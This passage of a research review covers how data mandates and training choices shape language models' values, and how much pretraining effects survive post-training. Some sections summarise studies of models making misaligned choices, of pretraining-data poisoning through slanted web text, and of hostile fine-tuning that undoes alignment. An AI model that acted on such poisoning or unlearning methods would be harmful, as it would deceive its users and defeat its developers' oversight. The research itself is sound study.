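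Text added at the very end did better. Tice and colleagues trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. After post-training, with the system prompt, it scored 9.4 per cent, almost the same as the model that had seen ten times as many synthetic documents.

Documents added late in training had a larger effect on the base model, but a larger share of that effect was lost in post-training. With the system prompt, 51 per cent of the effect remained when the documents were added in midtraining and 55 per cent when they were added at the very end, compared with 68 per cent when they were spread throughout. Many experiments use continued pretraining and test only the base model, so they will tend to exaggerate the text's effect on a finished chatbot. A quota that covers the whole corpus would have a smaller effect at first, but that effect may last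 better.

### Filtering compared with adding text

A mandate can exclude some kinds of data or require a minimum share of them, and Tice and colleagues tested something like each. For the filtered model, they removed every document that matched any of a list of terms, such as "OpenAI" and "Skynet", or that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside words such as "kills" or "deceives". They removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents this way and replaced them with more of the remaining text.

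Filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, and adding about 1 per cent of good examples lowered it by 36. After post-training, with the system prompt, the reductions were 6 points for filtering and 24 for adding examples. Doing both was barely better than adding examples alone. With the system prompt, the combined model made misaligned choices 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for the model with only the added examples. Without the prompt, the combined model did slightly worse.

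The filter's crudeness is part of the explanation. It had to catch nearly everything, so it also caught harmless pages, including a podcast transcript advertising a course on networking. It removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the hostile text, which left the model little text from which to learn how an AI should act. A more precise filter might do better, but it still wouldn't add good examples.

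Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with harmful requests in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. For the others, at some point in training, they added harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, along with sample conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. The safest were those that started receiving the added material after 20 or 60 per cent of training, and starting in the middle of training also worked best after instruction tuning.

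A plausible reason is that training data with no mention of a dangerous subject also has no examples of anyone refusing to help with it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because a model that starts training on the rewritten pages later also trains on fewer of them.

This suggests that excluding text would be a weaker tool for a government than adding it. Deleting every foreign article that criticises the country would leave the model with less criticism, but also with fewer replies to it. However, the comparison overstates how well a real quota would work, because both teams used documents that language models had written for the purpose. One per cent of such text carries far more of the intended message than 1 per cent of whatever a country happens to publish. State-scripted news is closer to purpose-written text than an ordinary national web archive is.

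### Bad examples that led to better models

The oddest result in Tice's table comes from the model whose training data included text about misbehaving AI systems throughout. As a base model it scored 50.8 per cent, 6.1 points worse than the baseline. After post-training with the system prompt it scored 20.9 per cent against the baseline's 33.5, which is 12.6 points better. Because the gap reversed, retention was about −200 per cent. The size of that figure means little, since the initial gap was so small, but the reversal appeared with every system prompt the team tried.

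Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had already found this with toxic language. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text from C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus. A standard classifier then scored the models' output from 0 to 100 for toxicity:

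| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After preference optimisation (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the base model 8.1 points worse, but made the model 11.4 points better after DPO. Fine-tuning produced only a slight reversal. On a second set of prompts, the benefit after DPO was larger, with a score of 13.0 against 29.7. The benefit levelled off when 4chan text made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the data, and had begun to shrink at 20 per cent.

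Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled with others, and adding more examples of it reduced the entanglement. The same may happen with toxicity. If a model trains on little abusive text, its internal direction for abuse overlaps with its directions for other concepts, so training against abuse disturbs them too. With plenty of abusive text, the model can represent abuse separately, and post-training can suppress it with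 less effect on other concepts. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the internal activity of Olmo-1B detected toxic text slightly but significantly better when the model had trained on 4chan.

The explanation may fit Tice's model less well. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples and before post-training, and the team could not explain why. Timing mattered here too. When the team added the bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end, the models were still 9 points worse than the baseline after post-training with the system prompt, retaining 39 and 32 per cent of the effect respectively.

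These reversals suggest that a mandate forcing a large amount of partisan text into a corpus could backfire. The model may form a clearer internal representation of the partisanship, which would make the partisanship easier to train away. But this would happen only if the developer's post-training pushed against the partisan view. Nearly all developers try to suppress abuse, but few have a reason to suppress a country's ordinary opinions about pensions.

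### Small doses of favouritism between companies

Retention was far lower when Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured how much of a commercial preference survives post-training at different model sizes, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They were concerned that outsiders could put slanted text on public web pages that developers later collect. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had already shown that models trained on a little text favouring one product over another still showed the bias after post-training.

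The experiment used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short exchanges, all favouring the same company for various reasons, such as comfort or reliability. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and kept 20 for the test. The slanted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, which included none of the slanted text. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that named the favoured company.

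At the largest dose, the slanted text raised the score of every base model by about 20 points. Dividing the effect after fine-tuning by the effect before it gives these figures:

| Parameters | Effect in base model (0.1% dose) | Effect after fine-tuning (0.1% dose) | Retention, 0.1% dose | Retention, 0.01% dose | Retention, 0.001% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
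| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

Graf and colleagues report that retention falls from about 40 per cent in the smallest model to under 15 per cent in the two largest. That is true of the largest dose, but retention was often higher at smaller doses. In the 1.3-billion model, the remaining effect was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points across doses that differed a hundredfold, so using more slanted text did not produce a larger lasting effect. Effects of 2 or 3 points may also be noise, because the test had only 20 items for each pair of companies.

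In the larger models, how much of the effect remained depended on the format of the text. At 1.3 billion parameters, an effect of 2 to 3 points remained when the team labelled the text as an exchange between a user and an assistant, or with "Q" and "A", but none remained without labels (−0.3 points). Most of the text a quota would add has no such labels, since newspapers and government websites are not written as conversations. Even the unlabelled passages consisted of a question and an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary articles.

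### Whether models drift back

Companies sometimes train a model further after post-training to adapt it to their own uses, and this could in principle bring back its pretraining values. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it does, and call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all the data it has trained on. If further training disturbs the model a little, its fit to each earlier dataset gets worse, and the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

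$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{post}}| \, \Delta_{\text{post}},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the loss of fit. Post-training accounts for about 0.7 per cent of the Olmo 3 family's training text. On this theory, a small disturbance would damage the fit to the post-training data about 140 times as much as the fit to the rest. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including one about how the data is distributed, and the team regards that assumption as its main theoretical weakness.

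One experiment tested whether fine-tuned models return to their earlier behavior more easily than they move away from it. Researchers saved versions of three Llama models at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. That fits the theory, but it could also mean that the outputs of the earlier versions are easier to predict.

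The other test fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most examples in the first round did best at first, but declined fastest in the second. The decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which is worrying if the pattern continues at the scale of commercial systems.

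Ji and colleagues' second round of training pushed directly against the first, so they did not measure retention. Tice's team tested harmless further training by giving their post-trained models another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. So a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its product manuals probably won't revive whatever the model originally learned about politics from the corpus, but someone who sets out to undo the post-training may need very few examples.

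Good pretraining did not protect against hostile fine-tuning either. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all of them, including the model with good examples throughout, also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Even if a mandate put a country's values into a base model, a later developer could still train them out.

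### Why the results differ

Retention in these experiments ranges from well below zero to about 80 per cent, and model size does not explain the range. In Graf's models, retention fell as size increased. If that trend held generally, almost nothing would be retained at 6.9 billion parameters, but Tice and colleagues found 61 to 81 per cent at that size. Graf's trend may be partly due to the team fine-tuning every model with the same learning rate, since larger models usually need a lower one.

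The amount of text is a more likely explanation, though its variety probably matters more. Tice's team used about 1 per cent of the corpus, ten times Graf's largest dose. But in Graf's experiment, a hundredfold increase in the dose made no lasting difference to the largest model. Graf increased the dose by repeating the same 40 passages, and at the largest dose the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have been trained on each one thousands of times. Tice's model was trained on millions of different documents, so it could learn a general rule instead of a set of phrases.

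Whether post-training covers the same subject as the pretraining change also matters, but the results are mixed. When post-training discouraged toxicity, the effect of the 4chan text reversed. One would expect an effect to survive if post-training didn't address its subject, and Tice and colleagues found this. Their post-training data included over 100,000 safety examples, but these dealt mostly with users asking for harmful things and hardly at all with an AI seeking power. However, Graf's fine-tuning removed most of the preference even though the data presumably contained little about Boeing and Airbus.

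*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) also found that unrelated training can erase an effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible, and a second on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. On their test of moral reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 76.8 per cent and the second 40.4. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals, the copies scored 47.9 and 41.7. After 5,000, they scored 52.2 and 51.7, and the difference was no longer significant.

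The comparison was uneven because the documents contained 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.2 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains why their result contradicts Tice's. They taught the value to a model that had already been through post-training and then gave it more post-training, whereas Tice's team started with a base model. The test format may also have contributed. Tice and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and fine-tuning, so their models were already familiar with the format, while Graf's larger models had to transfer a preference from web text to a chat format.

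Values that run through a whole corpus may survive post-training better than values introduced by a few thousand added documents. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which developers build from ordinary language models and use to score answers during reinforcement learning. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, those based on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships.

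Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. About 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. Meta and Google had already post-trained the Llama and Gemma versions used, but the team found the same leanings in the companies' base models. Reward models help determine which answers a chatbot learns to give, so a leaning in the corpus could re-enter during the stage meant to correct it. However, the study compares entire base models, which differ in architecture and training method as well as data, so it can't show what changing one part of the data mix would do.

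### Political values and language shares

None of these experiments changed the share of a language or a country in the corpus and then measured political values before and after post-training. They dealt with AI behaviour, toxic language, harmful requests, car makers and animals. The closest is the state-news experiment, where the effect on Llama 2 outlasted a light round of post-training, but that text came at the end of training. Continued pretraining on partisan news and Reddit posts also changed political scores, but those models were not then trained as assistants.

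Political opinion differs from the values in these experiments in some ways that favor its surviving post-training and others that don't. It is spread over millions of varied documents, which should help it last, as in Tice's experiment. But a corpus already contains several sides of most political arguments, so a quota changes their balance rather than introducing a new idea. Post-training data also contains political text, which in Olmo 3 leans further left than the pretraining corpus.

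The missing experiment, a proper quota test, is affordable. Each of Tice's runs cost about $35,000 including post-training, roughly an eighth of what the older price for GPT-1914 would imply for a model of that size. At that price, the fifteen runs needed would cost about $525,000.

The effect could still be hard to detect. If 68 per cent of it survived post-training, the shift of 0.12 calculated earlier for a 30 per cent Danish quota would shrink to 0.08. If only 14 per cent survived, as Graf and colleagues found in their largest model, the remaining shift would be less than 0.02, well below the test's standard error of about 0.04.

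## How post-training data sets a model's values

The retention experiments changed the pretraining text and gave every model the same post-training. Other researchers have instead given copies of one base model different post-training data and measured how much the copies' answers diverge. These experiments cost much less than pretraining runs, and several deal directly with politics.

### One base model, two positions on immigration

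Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values of four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies of each model at regular intervals and tested the copies on their 550 value-laden questions. For each training stage, they report how much the average probability of a stance changed and how early in the stage it came close to its highest or lowest point.

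For SFT they used two popular datasets, neither meant to teach opinions. They took about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and about 47,000 examples from Alpaca. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 human examples.

Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

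The datasets differ in the same way. The team labelled the examples closest in subject to their test questions, and found that 72.3 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 per cent resembled refusals and only 38 per cent gave a balanced discussion, probably because the answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Alpaca's examples were supportive across the topics, which could reflect the agreeable tone of synthetic text more than a political position.

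### Preference data that contains a disagreement

Next, the team trained these models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the earlier model. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the frozen copy of the model and largely stops adjusting the model once the better answer leads by a set margin.

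Most of the changes caused by ordinary preference data were small compared with those caused by WildChat, but Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that such data causes "minimal to no value drift" is a little too strong. On the three topics with reported figures for UltraFeedback, DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13, but SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for climate action by 0.27. Both increases are larger than the rise in support for immigration that Alpaca caused.

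Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test it, they built a dataset in which the two answers disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. In one run the team marked the supporting answers as better, and in another the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed in the smaller Llama, which had already been through SFT on WildChat:

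| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO reduced the probability of a neutral answer on abortion by about 0.85 in both runs, so the model must have been neutral nearly all the time before. Afterward, it firmly supported whichever side was labeled as preferred.

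The comparison of methods is less reliable than the comparison of datasets. The team used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could account for some of DPO's lead. PPO also moved stances further when the team weakened its penalty.

### A quota in the post-training data

The closest published test of a corpus quota varies the share of each group's opinions in post-training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions from American opinion surveys and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

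The team trained the models on half the questions, each in 25 wordings, and kept the other half for the test. They made eleven versions of each corpus, raising one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same, so changing the share didn't also change the topic or quality. Under a real quota, it would.

They trained three base models along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model gave eight answers to each prompt, and a program rewarded those that chose a target option. With a 70 per cent share, the target was the first group's answer 70 per cent of the time. On paths with more than one stage, every stage before the last used a balanced corpus.

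Let $p$ be the first group's share of the corpus, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the trained model gives the first and the second group's most common answer. The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its corpus does:

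$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5, \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

In one case from the study, Llama 3.1 8B went through balanced SFT and then DPO on a corpus in which 70 per cent of the answers were graduates' answers. Its agreement score was 0.97, so its amplification score was 0.27 out of a maximum of 0.30. If all its answers matched one group or the other, it gave the graduates' answer on 76 of the 78 questions covered in training.

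The table averages the amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures that contained both groups' answers. The highest possible average is 25 points, because the maximum score is limited by the mixture. When one group supplies 90 per cent of the corpus, for example, the score can be at most ten.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
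|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The figures for questions the corpus did not cover are negative because the models' answers moved in the same direction as the corpus, but less far than it leaned. The size of the shift depended on the subject. Over all eleven mixtures, the corpora were on average 27 points away from an even split. Llama's agreement scores on the party questions were 36 points away for covered questions and 19 for the rest. On the education questions, the figures were 37 and 9. Party may carry over better because a model can predict a Democrat's view on one issue from her views on others.

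Part of the amplification arises because the team scored only the option to which a model gave the highest probability. Suppose 70 per cent of the wordings of a question are paired with the graduates' answer. A model that learned those odds exactly would give that answer a probability of 0.7, so it would be the top option every time and the agreement score would be near 1. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most after SFT alone, but it did not disappear.

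Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then rose almost in proportion to the preference's share of the corpus, so a 70 per cent share gave roughly 70 per cent agreement. The models still learned the preference in their data, which for SFT and DPO now included a short justification of each answer, written by GPT-5.4.

The models' opinions still leaned further than those in the corpus after the team added five general-knowledge questions to the SFT data for every opinion question.

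The order of the options is a bigger problem for the study. During training, each question's options always had the same numbers. When the team reversed the order in the test, the effect usually reversed too, and a model trained on more Democratic answers agreed less with Democrats. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to pick a position in the list. Using letters instead of numbers also weakened the effect. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how the mix of survey answers in training affects a model's own survey answers, but much weaker evidence about what the model would write in an essay on taxes.

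### Undoing a preference

Developers often need to correct a lean that a model acquired in an earlier stage of training. To test whether further training can do this, Liu and colleagues began with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0 to 0.99, and trained each version further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to an even balance when the new corpus was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. DPO preserved more of the old preference. A model whose SFT data had been entirely Republican still leaned Republican after DPO on a corpus that was 60 per cent Democratic, and became neutral only at 70 per cent.

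GRPO could fail altogether, as when the same Republican model stayed Republican even though the program rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers, so if all eight answers are Republican, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Combining DPO and GRPO generally made a preference even harder to remove. When DPO came first, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions stayed unbalanced whatever the final mixture.

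A balanced dataset in the last stage therefore does not guarantee a balanced model. Models with similar scores can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The team prompted models to disregard the question and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, this reversed 39 per cent of the relevant answers in those that had started neutral and become Democratic, but only 14 per cent in those that had been Democratic from the start.

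A small amount of further training can change a settled preference. Fine-tuning the two-stage models on 40 examples of the other party's answers reversed 20 to 39 per cent of the relevant answers, even though none of the examples came from the questions in that test.

### Values passed on through unrelated tasks

Much post-training data, including some of Olmo 3's, now comes from other models. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is called distillation. A developer might assume that a teacher's answers to arithmetic problems carry no political content.

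Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teacher models that leaned towards opposite groups. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: sentence puzzles, general-knowledge questions and school arithmetic. The team then trained three small models on the answers, with no opinion questions in the data, and gave them an opinion survey.

Students of opposite teachers leaned slightly apart, each in its own teacher's direction. This happened with all three kinds of task, including arithmetic, but the effect was small. On the questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points on average, while the students' differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, or 2 to 9 per cent of the teachers' gap.

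Some of this may be a habit of choosing certain numbers. On the sentence puzzles, where the options were "1" and "2", some teachers chose "1" only 13 per cent of the time and others 95 per cent, although it was the right answer about half the time. A student could copy that habit and appear to have an opinion in a survey with numbered options. This explains the arithmetic result less easily, since those problems had no options.

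### Political fine-tuning

Other researchers have set out to give a model an ideology. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to select suitable posts and write an instruction that each post could answer, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. They also used it to write pairs of opposing answers for DPO, 2,800 for the right-leaning version and 2,300 for the left-leaning one.

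Researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to questions about politicians, parties and ideology from 0 (left) to 20 (right). During training, scores rose towards 20 for the right-leaning models and fell for the left-leaning Llama. Their results on the Political Compass test moved in the same directions.

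This is good evidence that a small team can change a model's politics cheaply, but it doesn't measure the change precisely. The list of five test questions includes one of them twice, and the results are shown in charts without a statistical comparison.

Agiza and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on text not arranged as instructions and answers, and found it much less effective. Most of the text a quota would add is of this kind. However, the comparison rests on a single chart, so it can't show how large the difference is.

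### English training and answers in other languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found little sign that text in a country's own language protects a model's answers in that language from political fine-tuning in English, as a government might hope. They asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, about the 239 statements from voting-advice sites that Ceron's team also used. Only six models answered consistently enough to analyse.

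Overall, no other language's answers were significantly further left or right than the English ones. There were a few differences on single issues. For example, German, Spanish and Italian answers were more favourable to environmental protection. The overall similarity could mean that the model's opinions are shared across languages, or that it has separate opinions in each language that happen to agree. To find out which, the team changed the model's opinions in English only and checked whether its answers in the other languages changed too.

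One study used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train two versions each of Phi-3.5, which has about 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. One version learned to agree with left-wing statements and reject right-wing ones, and the other learned the opposite. The training data came from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements in English-language election manifestos. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples.

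The answers shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Phi showed no significant differences between languages after the training. The right-wing version of Llama differed significantly between languages on the welfare state, but not on most issues. Both models already leaned left, so the right-wing training moved them further than the left-wing training did.

When Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write short opinionated texts instead of agreeing or disagreeing, the shifts were in the same direction, but nearly all the models still leaned left, even those with right-wing training. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much such training changes what a model writes.

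All five languages are Western and have plenty of text online. The team expects languages with less pretraining text to be even less likely to differ from English, but suggests Chinese or Arabic might behave differently. R1 1776, which stayed partly censored in Chinese, may be an example.

### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Reward models can lean politically even if nobody trains them on political opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets meant to teach them to prefer true statements to false ones. They then had the models score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

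The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. Public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned the same way, and larger models leaned more strongly. The lean may come from subtle political cues in the truthfulness datasets, or from the base model, as Christian's team found for words such as "Freedom" and "Love". In the second case, an effect of pretraining would look like an effect of post-training.

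### How much post-training decides

The strongest case for post-training is that a few thousand examples changed stances that trillions of tokens of pretraining text had helped to form. Pretraining also had little visible effect on the results in the study by Liu and colleagues. After SFT on a balanced corpus of 2,500 examples, the three base models agreed with Democrats on 47, 52 and 41 per cent of the party questions outside their training data. With about 100 questions, none of these figures clearly differs from 50 per cent, even though English web text leans left.

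Across all three pairs of groups, the companies' own instruction-tuned versions of similar models were an average of 14.3 points away from an even split, compared with 7.9 for the models with balanced SFT. Much of the lean in a finished chatbot could therefore come from its developer's choice of post-training data. In Olmo 3, that data leans further left than the pretraining corpus.

But the base model still matters. Bhatia and colleagues gave Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B the same SFT data and the same opposing pairs for DPO. The probability of the favoured stance changed as follows:

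| Topic | Llama, support favoured | Qwen, support favoured | Llama, opposition favoured | Qwen, opposition favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.37 | +0.57 | +0.08 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.75 | +0.63 | +0.23 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.62 |

The two models moved towards support by similar amounts, but Qwen moved much less towards opposition. Its pretraining text may have made opposing positions harder to learn. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

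None of these studies varied the pretraining data, so they can't show how much that data determines a model's values. They show that post-training can override an existing stance, but not that pretraining has no influence. To compare the two, researchers could pretrain models on two different corpora, apply the same two kinds of post-training to copies of each model, and measure the values of all four combinations.

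The studies also tested mainly subjects that their training data covered. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on questions outside that data, even though the questions came from the same surveys and divided the same groups. Users ask many questions that no developer can anticipate, such as whether two villages should merge their schools. The model's answers to these depend on the opinions it learned about related subjects and on what remains from pretraining.

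## What a corpus quota can achieve, what it costs and how it can be evaded

A developer who has to meet a corpus quota must first find enough text. If the quota is a share $q$ of a training run of $T$ tokens, and only $U$ different tokens of suitable text exist, the developer has to go over that text

$$r = \frac{qT}{U}$$

times. Take a run of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the length of Olmo 3's pretraining, and a language with 100 billion tokens of usable text. A 30 per cent quota calls for 4.5 trillion tokens, which means 45 passes. If the text can bear only four passes, the language can fill no more than 2.7 per cent of the run. The developer could also keep the 30 per cent and shorten the run, at the price of a weaker model:

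| Passes over the text | Largest share of a 15-trillion-token run | Longest run with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| 10 | 6.7% | 3.3 trillion tokens |
| 20 | 13.3% | 6.7 trillion tokens |
| 45 | 30% | 15 trillion tokens |

### How much repetition a model can take

The limit of four passes comes from experiments in 2023 that repeated a model's entire corpus. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), four passes did almost no harm, further passes helped noticeably up to about 16, and the gains ended at about 40.

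Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated tokens with fresh ones in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. On the second pass, a token was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

passes, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about ten passes. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model behind the formula was about 200 times smaller.

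A quota requires repeating only part of the corpus, which does less harm than repeating all of it. Sedova's team trained more than 2,000 models of up to 805 million parameters, many of them on a small stock of German, French or Swahili text mixed with unlimited English. Results in the scarce language were best after as many as 15 to 20 passes over its text, because the fresh English kept the models from just memorising it. In the example above, that would allow a share of 10 to 13 per cent. But repetition began to harm larger models after fewer passes, and commercial models are far larger than any the team trained.

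Giving a language a larger share of the corpus does not always make a model better at that language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) gave their models only 200 million tokens of Arabic, plus as much English as they needed, and looked for the Arabic share at which the models best predicted Arabic text. It was 33 per cent for a model with 380 million parameters, 14 per cent at 600 million and 10 per cent at 1.43 billion. The larger models also trained for longer, so 10 per cent still meant about 49 passes through the Arabic text by the end of the largest run, though the best version of the model may have come earlier. Models trained on Arabic alone scored at most 32 per cent on an easy multiple-choice test in Arabic, where guessing gives 25. So even a government that cares only about a model's Arabic should want plenty of English in the corpus.

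Too much repetition can also waste computing power. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) repeated a tenth of the training tokens and varied how often each document appeared. At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that each extra pass through the data did more damage than the one before. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small, reduced the damage by about 70 per cent, so developers have some room to adapt.

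A fixed percentage makes a poor quota because the best share of a scarce source falls as the training run gets longer. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web pages. For their largest model, the best mix in a run one-sixteenth as long was 85 percentage points away from the best mix in the full run. A legislator who copies a figure from a small pilot project could therefore set a quota far from the best share for a commercial model.

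These experiments measured how well models predict text and answer test questions, not what values they express, so they leave open whether repetition could strengthen an opinion even while making the model's writing worse. The little evidence there is suggests it doesn't strengthen opinions. In the experiment with rival companies, repeating the same 40 passages a hundred times as often did not give the biggest model a larger preference after fine-tuning.

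### How developers already raise small languages

Developers often give small languages more than their natural share without any law. The usual method samples each language in proportion to its size raised to a power below one. If language $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, its share of training is

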